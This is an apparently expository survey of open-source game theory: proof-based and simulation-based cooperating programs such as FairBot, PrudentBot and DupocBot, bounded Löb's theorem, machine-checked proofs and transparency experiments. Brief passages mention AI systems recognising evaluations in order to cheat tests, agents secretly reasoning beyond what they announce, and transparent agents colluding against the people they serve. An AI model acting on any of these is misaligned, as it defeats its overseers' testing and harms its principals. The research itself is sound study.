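Two versions of PrudentBot cooperate when each one's check against DefectBot uses a system that proves the consistency of the system the other uses to search for cooperation. The original PrudentBot fails to cooperate with the version that uses PA+1 and PA+2 because its check would need PA+1 to prove its own consistency. Using PA+1 instead of PA to search for cooperation makes that version harder for other agents to predict. Using PA+100 instead of PA+1 in the check against DefectBot makes an agent better at predicting others without making it harder to predict, at least in these contests.

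A stronger proof system can also make an agent's behavior harder for others to prove. Suppose an opponent cooperates if PA proves that its partner cooperates with it and PA+2 proves that its partner defects against CooperateBot. The original PrudentBot passes this test, as the level table shows. The version with PA+100 also defects against CooperateBot, because PA+100 has no proof that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. But proving that this search fails takes at least PA+101, so the opponent can't verify the defection and rejects this version. Any search creates this problem if another agent needs to prove that it fails.

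### A bot that looks only at its own game

*Yet more modal combat* objects to the way PrudentBot checks how its opponent would act against DefectBot. A real-world opponent that faced DefectBot instead of PrudentBot might notice something odd and decide that investigating it mattered more than the game. A commenter replies that this doesn't happen in the formal model, where PrudentBot only works out what the opponent's program does with a different input.

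The post proposes an agent that considers only how the opponent treats it. The agent has two sound proof systems, a weak one (W) and a strong one (S). It cooperates if S can prove that the opponent cooperates and W cannot. Otherwise it defects. One commenter calls it EsotericBot, because it cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation is not obvious.

Let W be PA and S be PA+1. EsotericBot defects against CooperateBot, whose cooperation PA can prove, and gets a payoff of 3. It is unexploitable because S is sound. It also cooperates with its own copy. Each copy cooperates only if its PA search fails, so PA cannot prove that either cooperates, but PA+1 can. Once the PA searches fail, the copies behave like two FairBots that use PA+1.

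EsotericBot and FairBot defect against each other. Commenters on the post explain that EsotericBot cooperates only if its search in W fails, so if FairBot proved that EsotericBot would cooperate, it would also prove W consistent. FairBot cannot do that if W and its own system are both PA.

The explanation is correct, but it suggests that a FairBot with a stronger proof system would succeed, and according to the post, its design does cooperate with some FairBots. A FairBot that uses PA+1 is a fair test of this, because PA+1 proves that PA is consistent. The test starts with EsotericBot's action.

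| Level | Against its copy | Against FairBot with PA | Against FairBot with PA+1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D, D | D, C | D, C |
| 1 | C, C | D, D | D, C |
| 2 and above | C, C | D, D | D, D |

The stronger FairBot settles one level later but still defects. A more general argument shows that no increase in FairBot's strength would help. Let T be any consistent system that contains basic arithmetic, and suppose a FairBot using T could prove that EsotericBot cooperates with it.

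1. FairBot would find the proof and cooperate.
2. Its search would then be a finite calculation with a definite result. If W contains basic arithmetic, W would prove that FairBot cooperates.
3. EsotericBot would find W's proof and defect. This too would be a finite calculation, so T would prove that EsotericBot defects.
4. T would now prove both that EsotericBot cooperates and that it defects, which a consistent system cannot do.

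So FairBot finds no proof and defects, and EsotericBot also defects because S is sound. The commenters identified something FairBot would have to prove, but proving it is not enough. FairBot's cooperation would result from a successful search, and even a W as weak as Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction, can prove that such a search succeeded. The argument rules out strong FairBots as partners, as well as the "weak" ones that one commenter suggested giving up.

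If W proves nothing, EsotericBot is just a FairBot that uses S, and it cooperates with other FairBots. But it also cooperates with CooperateBot, which defeats the purpose of the design. To treat the two differently, W would have to be strong enough to prove that CooperateBot cooperates but too weak to follow FairBot's search to its end. Limiting the length of W's proofs might achieve this, but no choice of axioms that includes basic arithmetic can.

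### A partner that only a stronger agent can read

WaitFairBot_K, from the previous discussion of why no modal agent is best, is an opponent that rewards strength. Write □ᴷ for K boxes in a row. Its formula against an opponent X is

WaitFairBot_K cooperates ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X cooperates with WaitFairBot_K).

The part after ∧ is the condition that PA+K proves X cooperates, which by itself would define an ordinary FairBot using PA+K. The part before ∧ adds the condition that PA+K is consistent. This is true, so it never stops WaitFairBot_K from cooperating, but PA+K cannot prove it. As a result, no system below PA+(K+1) can prove that WaitFairBot_K cooperates.

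Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough, but a stronger proof system can raise the value of K at which the agent fails. A FairBot that uses PA+(K+1) can prove the extra condition, and it and WaitFairBot_K then cooperate by the usual Löbian argument.

When K = 0, the FairBot that can cooperate with WaitFairBot₀ uses PA+1, but this stronger proof system keeps PrudentBot from cooperating with it. PrudentBot checks in PA+1 whether its opponent defects against DefectBot. Proving this for a FairBot that uses PA+1 requires the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove, so the check fails. The table shows each FairBot's payoff.

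| Opponent | FairBot with PA | FairBot with PA+1 |
|---|---|---|
| WaitFairBot₀ | 0 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 0 |

No modal agent can get a payoff of 2 from both PrudentBot and WaitFairBot₀. PrudentBot cooperates only with agents that PA+1 proves will defect against DefectBot, and these agents defect against DefectBot from level 1 onwards. At level 0, WaitFairBot₀ defects against everyone, just as DefectBot does. A modal agent's action at level 1 depends only on what happened at level 0, so any agent that PrudentBot cooperates with must also defect against WaitFairBot₀ at level 1. WaitFairBot₀ then defects against that agent at every later level.

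The FairBot with PA+1 could regain PrudentBot's cooperation by committing to PA. This applies Mennen's remedy to a prediction: PrudentBot would only need to prove that FairBot finds no proof of DefectBot's cooperation, which PA+1 can prove about PA, and wouldn't need to believe anything FairBot had proved. A stronger proof system helps an agent predict its opponents, but it can also stop them from predicting the agent when they need to know that its searches fail.

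## What changes when agents can search only for proofs of limited length?

FairBot's unlimited search never ends if no proof exists, so a real program needs a limit. DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a proof budget. It checks every possible proof of up to k symbols, cooperates if one of them proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Its search always ends because only finitely many texts have k or fewer symbols.

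Critch measures proofs in symbols rather than lines, since a three-line proof is useless if its first line is too long for any computer to store. The length limit matters even against the simplest opponents. Critch and colleagues illustrate this with CupodBot(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which is TrustBot with a length limit. It defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. With a limit of 10 symbols, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot and gets −1, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion symbols, about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

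Two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each can search only for proofs of limited length. This is surprising because a proof that one copy cooperates would seem to have to describe a search for a proof that describes another search, and so on, which would exceed any finite budget. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the two copies would do, around 95 per cent expected both to run out of budget and defect.

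### A bounded version of Löb's theorem

Let □_k φ be the sentence "φ has a proof of at most k symbols". Critch's theorem applies to a statement p(k) that depends on the length limit k, such as "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy".

**Bounded Löb's theorem.** Suppose a system S proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. Then, for some number K, S proves that p(k) is true for every k > K. In symbols, if S ⊢ ∀k (□_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k)), then for some K, S ⊢ ∀k > K, p(k).

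The theorem has four conditions:

- S can express every computable function.
- S can write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does.
- S allows abbreviations, so a proof has to write out a long expression only once.
- f(k) grows fast enough to leave room for checking proofs. Let E(k) be the number of symbols S needs to verify a proof of k symbols. Then f(k) must outgrow E(c·log k) for every constant c.

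Critch expects E(k) to be roughly a fixed multiple of k in practical systems, in which case f(k) only has to outgrow log k.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ(k), which says "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". The function g grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k).

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. S can verify that proof in about E(g(k)) symbols. Combining the verification with ψ(k) itself gives a proof of p(k), which fits into f(k) symbols when k is large.
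2. By the theorem's hypothesis, p(k) is then true. So S has shown that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k). This is exactly what ψ(k) says, so S has proved ψ(k) for all large k at once.
3. That general proof has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular k takes only about log k further symbols, mostly to write down k. For large k, the result is shorter than g(k).
4. So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and by step 2, p(k) is true.

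For DupocBot, let p(k) be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy" and let f(k) be k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. The theorem then implies that the copies cooperate for every k above some threshold. This involves no regress because a single general argument covers all large budgets, and only its numeral for k grows.

A program that searches for a proof by trying every text in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the proof's length. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. Critch and colleagues note that both programs would finish in a tiny fraction of a second if they tried the right proof first, and conjecture that a version with a smarter search could run on an ordinary computer.

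### Partners with different budgets

Critch also considers agents with unequal budgets m and n, but gives them an extra allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's program. If the allowance grows quickly enough, the agents cooperate whenever m and n both exceed a single threshold. The agents may come from different designers, as long as each provably cooperates when there is a proof within its budget that the other cooperates.

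Plain DupocBots make no allowance for the length of the opponent's program, and no single threshold guarantees cooperation between all pairs of them. A proof about DupocBot(n) has to name that program, which means including the number n. If n has more than m binary digits, no such proof fits into m symbols. DupocBot(m) therefore defects, and DupocBot(n) defects too, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Critch's allowance removes this obstacle because a longer n makes the opponent's program longer, which raises the length limit for proofs about it.

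Bounded Löb's theorem covers plain DupocBots whose proof-length limits follow a simple rule, such as k and 2k. If a proof of at most k/2 symbols showed that both cooperate, a few more lines would turn it into the proof that each program searches for. The theorem then applies with f(k) = k/2, and the two cooperate once k is large enough.

### Self-fulfilling cooperation and defection

CupodBot never defects against a cooperator, because it defects only when it has a proof that its opponent does. But by bounded Löb's theorem, two copies of CupodBot(k) defect against each other when k is large, just as two TrustBots do. Critch and colleagues conclude that human institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first move from policies like CupodBot's to policies like DupocBot's. Otherwise, greater openness could lead two institutions to defect because each predicts that the other will.

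DupocBot also gives other agents a reason to be legible. An opponent whose code is too complicated to analyse within k symbols gets no reward for cooperating, while one that cooperates in an easily verified way gets 2. Critch and colleagues ask under what conditions a population containing DupocBots would evolve until every agent rewarded legible cooperation.

The result also holds when agents choose with some randomness. Suppose an agent looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. If the proof budget is large enough, two copies of this agent both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. When q is 0.9, that is at least 80 per cent, or 81 per cent if their random choices are independent.

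Another agent, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Two copies of CIMCIC cooperate for large k, though one might expect them to wait for each other forever. CIMCIC also cooperates with DupocBot.

Critch and colleagues list ten open problems. Some are to develop general tools, such as a version of provability logic that keeps track of proof lengths, or new agents, such as a PrudentBot with a limit on proof length. Others are to determine only what happens when two particular programs meet, such as DupocBot(k) and CupodBot(k). They conjectured that for large k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

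A symmetry argument almost proves the conjecture, but it assumes that the proof system treats cooperation and defection alike, which it might not. The argument is that the programs look like mirror images, so they should take opposite actions, and since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it should be the one that defects. But a statement about cooperation might have a proof of exactly k symbols while the corresponding statement about defection needs k+1. One search would then succeed and the other would fail.

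### Exchanging the two actions

Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcome of the match for a proof system, S, in which the symmetry is exact. S adds to PA two constants, one for cooperation and one for defection, and an axiom that one of them equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. S also includes the same axiom with the two constants exchanged. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

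1. Take any proof in S and exchange the two constants throughout. The axioms of PA do not mention them, the two new axioms turn into each other, and every logical step remains valid. The result is a proof of the exchanged statement, with the same length.
2. Exchange the two actions everywhere in DupocBot(k), including in the statement it searches for. The result is CupodBot(k).
3. The two programs' searches therefore succeed or fail together when they play each other. So the programs take opposite actions.
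4. DupocBot cannot cooperate while its opponent defects. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Step 3 needs some care because a sentence of arithmetic refers to a program by a code number, and exchanging the constants doesn't change an ordinary numeral. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build each program's name out of the two constants, so that exchanging them turns it into the name of the mirror-image program.

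The result holds for every k and confirms the conjecture for S. DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1. The proof does not carry over directly to a system that codes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, because statements about cooperation and statements about defection might then have proofs of different lengths.

In this match, DupocBot defects because it finds no proof that CupodBot will cooperate, and CupodBot cooperates because it finds no proof that DupocBot will defect. CupodBot cooperates at every budget, but no proof of this is short enough for a DupocBot with the same budget to find.

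Duclaux and colleagues also show that DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", defects against CooperateBot. Critch and colleagues had said that it would cooperate, because CooperateBot never defects. But in formal logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects would also prove the statement DIMCID is looking for. DIMCID would find that proof and defect. By bounded Löb's theorem, it therefore defects against any given opponent once k is large enough. This also answers another of the ten problems, because it means that DupocBot and DIMCID both defect when they meet.

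### Checking the proofs by machine

Such arguments are easy to get wrong, as the DIMCID example shows. Duclaux and colleagues checked theirs in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a small trusted program can verify. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. Agents built on large language models wrote most of it, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove. Readers don't have to trust the agents, because Lean checks every step, but they do have to agree that the definitions capture the intended ideas. The results depend on ten definitions and an existing library of mathematical logic. The formalisation also covers the programs in the team's experiments with partial information.

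About 96,000 of those lines prove a bound on how long a proof can become when it is verified inside the system. Critch and colleagues had assumed that verification multiplies the length by at most a constant. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for S, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough for bounded Löb's theorem because the only proofs that need to be verified are very short compared with k.

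A. M. Berns has separately formalised the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues in Lean. This formalisation allows proofs of any length, so it does not address the effects of limiting proof length.

### Proving that a search failed

If DupocBot has a budget of a trillion symbols and finds a 1,000-symbol proof, another agent only has to check those 1,000 symbols. A failed search leaves no such proof to check. PA cannot prove that any unlimited search for a PA proof fails. When the search has a budget, S can always prove the failure by going through the possible proofs one by one, but the resulting proof would be far longer than k symbols. A shorter proof may exist, but it might also exceed k symbols.

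A proof of what an agent will do cannot always fit within the length limit, as a program called AntiBot shows. When AntiBot plays a copy of itself, it searches for a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

1. The search cannot succeed. If it did, AntiBot would cooperate, so S would have proved a false statement, but S is sound.
2. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects.
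3. Suppose that whenever a search with budget k failed, S could prove in at most k symbols that the program takes its default action. Then S could prove in at most k symbols that AntiBot defects. AntiBot would have found that proof, which contradicts step 1.

So for at least some failed searches, no proof of the failure fits within the search's own length limit. S proves that AntiBot defects, but every proof has more than k symbols.

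### Ruling out short contradictions

These certificates are closely tied to the consistency of S. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a short contradiction in S would make most searches succeed. Let Con_S(n) be the statement that S has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols. By Gödel's second theorem, S cannot prove that Con_S(n) holds for every n. But S can prove Con_S(n) for each particular n, because that requires only a finite check. The length of the shortest such proof matters here.

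Duclaux and colleagues cite the result that, for some fixed ε > 0, every proof of Con_S(n) has at least n^ε symbols. This lower bound goes back to unpublished work by Harvey Friedman in 1979 and a 1986 paper by Pavel Pudlák.

AntiBot helps explain this bound. Suppose S had a k-symbol proof that AntiBot defects. S could then also prove that AntiBot would find this proof and cooperate, which is a contradiction. The full derivation would take k^d symbols, for some constant d. A proof that S has no contradiction of k^d symbols or fewer could therefore be extended slightly to prove that AntiBot defects, which we know takes more than k symbols. So if n is k^d, a proof of Con_S(n) needs roughly n^(1/d) symbols or more.

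The lower bound does not show that a certificate must exceed the budget. If ε were 1/2, for example, it would imply only that a proof of Con_S(1,000,000) needs at least 1,000 symbols, well within a budget of a million. Pudlák also proved an upper bound that is polynomial in n, so the certificate is much shorter than a list of every possible proof. But that upper bound can still be much larger than n. Two agents with the same budget need to know whether Con_S(n) has a proof of about n symbols, and Duclaux and colleagues know of no answer.

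### A match that depends on the answer

CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates with every opponent except CupodBot(k). It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's program is literally CupodBot(k), defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates.

Against DupocBot(k), CupodTrollBot searches for a proof of a false statement, so its search fails at every budget and it cooperates. DupocBot should therefore be able to cooperate in return, but it first has to prove, in at most k symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search fails.

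If S had a contradiction a little shorter than k symbols, a few more lines would turn it into a proof that DupocBot is CupodBot, and CupodTrollBot's search would succeed. Proving that the search fails therefore also rules out such a contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues show that if DupocBot finds its proof, then S can prove, in barely more than k symbols, that it has no contradiction of slightly fewer than k symbols. Nobody knows whether it can, so the outcome remains open:

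| Does DupocBot's proof fit into k symbols? | DupocBot's payoff | CupodTrollBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 2 |
| No | 3 | −1 |

Duclaux and colleagues decide 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, and the other nine depend on questions of this kind. They also define a PrudentBot with a budget, which answers another of Critch and colleagues' problems, but whether two copies of it cooperate is open for the same reason. The original PrudentBot avoided the difficulty by making one of its checks in a stronger system. That would help here too, because an agent with the consistency of S as an axiom can prove Con_S(n) in little more than the space it takes to write n. But all the programs in this framework use S, so they can only increase their budgets.

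For their main results, Duclaux and colleagues assume that these certificates do not fit, and then repeat the analysis assuming that they do. In one test, they simulated 1,000 populations of eight programs in which those with higher payoffs became more common. All 1,000 reached full cooperation under the first assumption. Under the second, 959 did, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. Whether the certificates fit is still an open question, and the answer determines the outcome of individual matches but makes little difference to this overall result.

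### Searching less to be readable

When an agent acts because a long proof search failed, a partner with the same limit on proof length may be unable to verify what the agent will do, even if the agent does exactly what the partner would like. For example, it has been proven that CupodBot always cooperates with a DupocBot that has the same limit, but DupocBot cannot verify this, so it defects.

CupodBot would do better in this match if it searched less. With a budget of only ten symbols, it cannot find a proof of anything relevant. S can prove this easily, because even the statement that CupodBot is looking for is longer than ten symbols. A DupocBot with a large budget k therefore verifies that CupodBot cooperates, and cooperates too. The table shows CupodBot's payoffs:

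| CupodBot's budget | Against DupocBot(k) | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | −1 |
| k | −1 | 0 |

The second column of payoffs shows the disadvantage of searching less. When CupodBot gives up the longer search, DupocBot can work out what it will do, but CupodBot is no longer protected from DefectBot.

CupodTrollBot can become readable without this drawback. It could keep its budget fixed while DupocBot's grows. A certificate for any fixed search has a fixed length, so it fits once DupocBot's budget is large enough. Better still, CupodTrollBot could compare its opponent's code directly with CupodBot's instead of searching for a proof that they match. The comparison is a short calculation, and a full record of it proves the result. CupodTrollBot would then treat every opponent as intended, and a DupocBot with a large enough budget could verify that CupodTrollBot cooperates.

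This remedy limits the length of the search without changing the axioms. It resembles stopping the search early, which made the Agent predictable in Agent Simulates Predictor. Adopting a weaker system without shortening the search might not be enough, because the other agent would still have to show that a long search fails.

### How large must the budget be?

Duclaux and colleagues prove some results for every proof-length limit k, including the one for DupocBot against CupodBot. They prove others, including cooperation between two copies of DupocBot, only for k above a threshold they do not calculate. They show that the proof needed for this cooperation exists and that its length is fixed except for the numeral for k, but they do not give that length.

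Levine poses the size of the threshold as an open problem for mathematicians. Suppose a system proves "if φ is provable, then φ" in k symbols. By Löb's theorem it also proves φ, and the problem is to find how long the shortest proof of φ might be. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn Löbian cooperation "from a possibility theorem into a budget". Levine suggests starting with two specific programs and a weak proof system, and computing the smallest proof-length limit at which the programs cooperate. Repeating this for a family of programs might show whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of their code.

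Levine also asks for an explicit threshold for two copies of FairBot with budget k, which are the same as two copies of DupocBot(k). He proposes to establish the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires and then use "the repaired cooperation argument". Several steps in Critch's proof need one function to exceed another for all large k. The published conditions require these inequalities to be true, but the argument also needs the system itself to prove them. Levine does not describe the repair in his statement of the problem, but his mention of internal domination suggests that it likely addresses this gap.

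For two copies of DupocBot, the functions are simple enough that this causes no trouble, and Duclaux and colleagues' Lean proof confirms that the copies cooperate. But calculating the threshold would require working out the constants in each inequality and finding the point from which every inequality holds.

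## How can the other agent check that the restriction is real?

An agent can announce that it will reason only in a weak proof system and secretly keep using a strong one, so the other agent needs evidence of how the first one decides. If it can read the source code, it can look for where the first agent hands control to a routine that searches only for proofs in the weak system. But the code may be too complicated to analyse, the other agent may see only part of it, and a trained neural network has no such routine.

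An agent that wants to accept another agent's theorems without seeing the proofs needs evidence about that agent's axioms. Research on open-source games deals mostly with evidence about actions.

### Running the other program

An agent can find out what a program will do by running it. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider this more practical than searching for proofs. It may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but an agent with a copy of the network can still run it.

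The simplest version fails when both programs use it, because each run of one program starts a run of the other and neither ever reaches a decision. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, describes the solution he had published in 2019, the ε-grounded FairBot. It works as follows:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate outright.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against the ε-grounded FairBot and do whatever the opponent does.

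If both players submit this program with ε = 0.05, each run has a 5 per cent chance of being the last in the chain, so the expected number of runs, including the first, is 1/0.05 = 20. Fewer than 1 per cent of chains exceed 100 runs. The last copy cooperates, the copy that ran it does the same, and so on back to the first. Both players therefore cooperate and get 2 each.

A player who submits DefectBot instead gets 0 in 95 per cent of games and 3 in the other 5 per cent, which is 0.15 on average. Defecting only some of the time also lowers the expected payoff. If a player's program defects with probability q, the simulation shows a defection with the same probability, and the player's expected payoff is 2 − 1.85q. For other values of ε it is 2 − (2 − 3ε)q, so no amount of defection raises it as long as ε is at most 2/3.

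Unlike the original FairBot, the ε-grounded version is slightly exploitable. Against DefectBot it scores −1 in 5 per cent of games, an average loss of 0.05 per game.

The method works because the opponent cannot distinguish a simulation from the real game, since its input in both cases is the code of the ε-grounded FairBot. The method requires enough computing power to run the opponent, which the Predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor did not have.

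Simulating an agent cannot confirm that it has reasoned only in a weak system, because an agent that cooperates after reasoning in PA behaves the same as one that cooperates after reasoning in ZFC.

### Provers and simulators together

Two designers may choose different methods of checking. One might submit a FairBot that searches for proofs, and the other an ε-grounded FairBot that runs its opponent. Oesterheld shows that these two programs cooperate:

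1. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with it. PA can establish this from FairBot's code.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. PA can establish this too.
3. PA therefore proves "if the ε-grounded FairBot provably cooperates, then it cooperates". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that it cooperates.
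4. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot does the same.

FairBot never runs its opponent, so there is no chain of simulations. CIMCIC's task is even easier. It looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and that statement follows directly from the ε-grounded FairBot's code, as in step 2, so CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot cooperates only if PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. An ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 fails this test because it cooperates with DefectBot 5 per cent of the time, and that small chance of cooperation is what prevents endless simulation. Oesterheld therefore changes the test to require a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is no more than 0.95.

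These proofs in PA have to deal with a program that uses chance, which Oesterheld models as a string of random bits that the program reads. If ε is 1/32, for example, the program cooperates outright when the first five bits are all 0. A proof that it defects against DefectBot with probability 31/32 then only has to cover the 32 possible values of those five bits.

Any two of these four programs cooperate with each other and form a program equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3 and θ is at most 1 − ε. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it doesn't reach mutual cooperation with any of them. The players therefore don't have to agree on a method of checking, as long as each method responds to what the other program does rather than how it is written. But the proofs mostly leave out limits on proof length, which matter most for PrudentBot.

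### More players and more outcomes

The ε-grounded FairBot can run only one opponent at a time. In a three-player game with ε at 0.05, a program that ran both of the others would start an average of 1.9 new runs. Each of these would start an average of 1.9 more, and the whole process would have only about a 5 per cent chance of ever finishing.

In some three-player games, a program can simulate one of the other two at random and copy what it does. But sometimes a player has to know who defected first to punish the right one. A single simulation is not enough to determine this, because a program that defects in it may be punishing the third player.

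Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program set at the start how deep its simulations will go. The program reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is 0, it acts at once. If the count is 3, it runs every player's program, including its own, with counts of 2, 1 and 0, by removing one, two or three numbers from the front of the sequence it passes on. Every run has a smaller count than the run that started it, so the process ends. The number of runs can still be enormous, but most are duplicates. If the programs store their results, the expected running time is finite and grows only polynomially with 1/ε.

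These simulations work like a repeated game in which each round has probability ε of being the last and players can punish actions from earlier rounds. If all programs read the same random sequence, they can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than their threat point, including outcomes that require correlated choices.

If each program draws its own random numbers, the players may fail to coordinate their punishments. In one example, three pirates share 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, but only one lawyer cannot stop a defector.

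Suppose pirate 1 defects three-quarters of the time. The other two pirates' programs can each detect this at most three-quarters of the time, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 does in the actual game. Both therefore hire lawyers in at most 9/16 of games, which leaves pirate 1 with an average of 10.75 pieces. If they punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 averages about 10.66. Both averages are higher than the 10 pieces it would get by cooperating. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no programs that use each other's code only by running it can sustain full cooperation among the pirates. Exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain in general is still an open question.

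The Prisoner's Dilemma is easier, at least with the payoffs used here. A player gains 3 if the other cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating, so each payoff is the sum of separate contributions from the two players. In such games, programs with independent random numbers can sustain every outcome that the players could reach by choosing independently, provided each player gets more than their threat point. This includes the lopsided outcome, with payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5, that programs in Tennenholtz's model could sustain by comparing their texts.

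Running a program more than once can also catch deviations that a single run would miss. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which one player can keep $3 or send it to another player, who receives double. The second player can return $4 and keep $2, or keep all $6. Suppose the first player runs the second player's program once and sends the money if the program returns $4. A program that keeps everything a quarter of the time passes this check three times out of four and earns $2.25 on average, more than the $2 it would earn by always returning $4. If the first player requires two independent runs to return $4, the same program earns only about $1.69 on average, and no rate of cheating earns more than $2.

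### Signals that reveal only part of a program

An agent often can't read the other's full code or run it freely. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. Their first result shows when this partial information is useless for cooperation. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, whatever program it submits and whatever it learns about its opponent, it could take any action by switching to a program that looks the same to the opponent.

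If both players have undetectable deviations, transparency adds nothing. The possible outcomes when each player submits one definite program are then the same as in the original game without programs, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. To see why, suppose two programs cooperate with each other. One player could switch to a program that defects but looks the same. The other program would receive the same information as before, so it would still cooperate, and the player who switched would get 3 instead of 2. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium. (The theorem does not cover players who choose their programs at random.)

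An agent could deviate undetectably by announcing that it reasons in PA and then using the stronger ZFC. If this can change its action without changing anything the other agent sees, the announcement cannot support cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, secretly using ZFC does no harm if it never changes the agent's action. The other agent therefore needs a signal that changes whenever the action changes, but it doesn't necessarily need to see the reasoning.

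Testing a program may not show that the restriction is real, because the program can behave differently on every input the other agent hasn't tested. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter cheating only if the program cannot distinguish real inputs from tests. They connect this to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to recognise when they are being tested. The ε-grounded FairBot meets the condition because it tests its opponent on the actual game they are playing.

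#### How much transparency does cooperation need?

Duclaux and colleagues then varied the amount of information in a population of eight programs. Four of these were CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four simulate how their opponent would treat some other program. TitForTatBot, for example, does whatever its opponent would do against CooperateBot.

Each program works out what it would do against every possible opponent. It adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a set threshold, called its caution. At a caution of 0.8, DupocBot cooperates if its opponent is at least 80 per cent likely to be one of these programs. This makes DupocBot exploitable, because its actual opponent may be a program it would otherwise not cooperate with.

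The experiment used two kinds of signal. With the behavioural signal, programs that act alike against most opponents are hard to tell apart. With the syntactic signal, programs are hard to tell apart if a few edits would turn one's code into the other's. A program's transparency is the share of the uncertainty about its identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so a transparency of 0.48 means the signal provides about 1.4 bits.

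The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at the threshold is abrupt. With the behavioural signal and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appears at 0.48. When Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common, every population reached full cooperation at or above the threshold. Below it, nearly all settled on mutual defection. The rest, in a few narrow ranges of the behavioural signal, kept cycling and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

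More cautious programs need more transparency, and programs that demand certainty need full transparency. An agent that relies only on proof demands certainty, so partial evidence that another agent has restricted itself would not be enough. An agent willing to act on probabilities could accept much less.

The exact thresholds depend partly on the assumption that proofs certifying a failed search do not fit within the programs' length limit. Whether this is true is still an open question. If the proofs do fit, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but at higher levels of caution it also occurs in separate ranges of lower transparency, so there is no single threshold.

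The other assumption behind the thresholds in the table is that programs add up probabilities. Both signals always give the highest probability to the opponent's true identity, so a program that took the likeliest candidate to be its opponent would be right at any transparency above zero. Programs that used the same signals differently might therefore cooperate at much lower levels of transparency.

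Agents that can read each other well enough to cooperate may also cooperate against the people they serve.

### From short programs to neural networks

This experiment uses only eight programs, each a few lines long. Duclaux and colleagues expect greater transparency to increase cooperation among advanced language models too, but they did not test any, and they acknowledge a wide gap between their toy programs and large neural networks. We therefore can't tell from the table how much two networks would need to know about each other. The theorem about undetectable deviations applies better to networks because it depends on what the other player can observe, not on how a program works inside.

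Reading a network is much harder than reading a short program. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* why one network cannot simply take another's weights as input. A network has millions of weights, so processing them would take too much computation. The weights also have no clear meaning on their own, and different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour.

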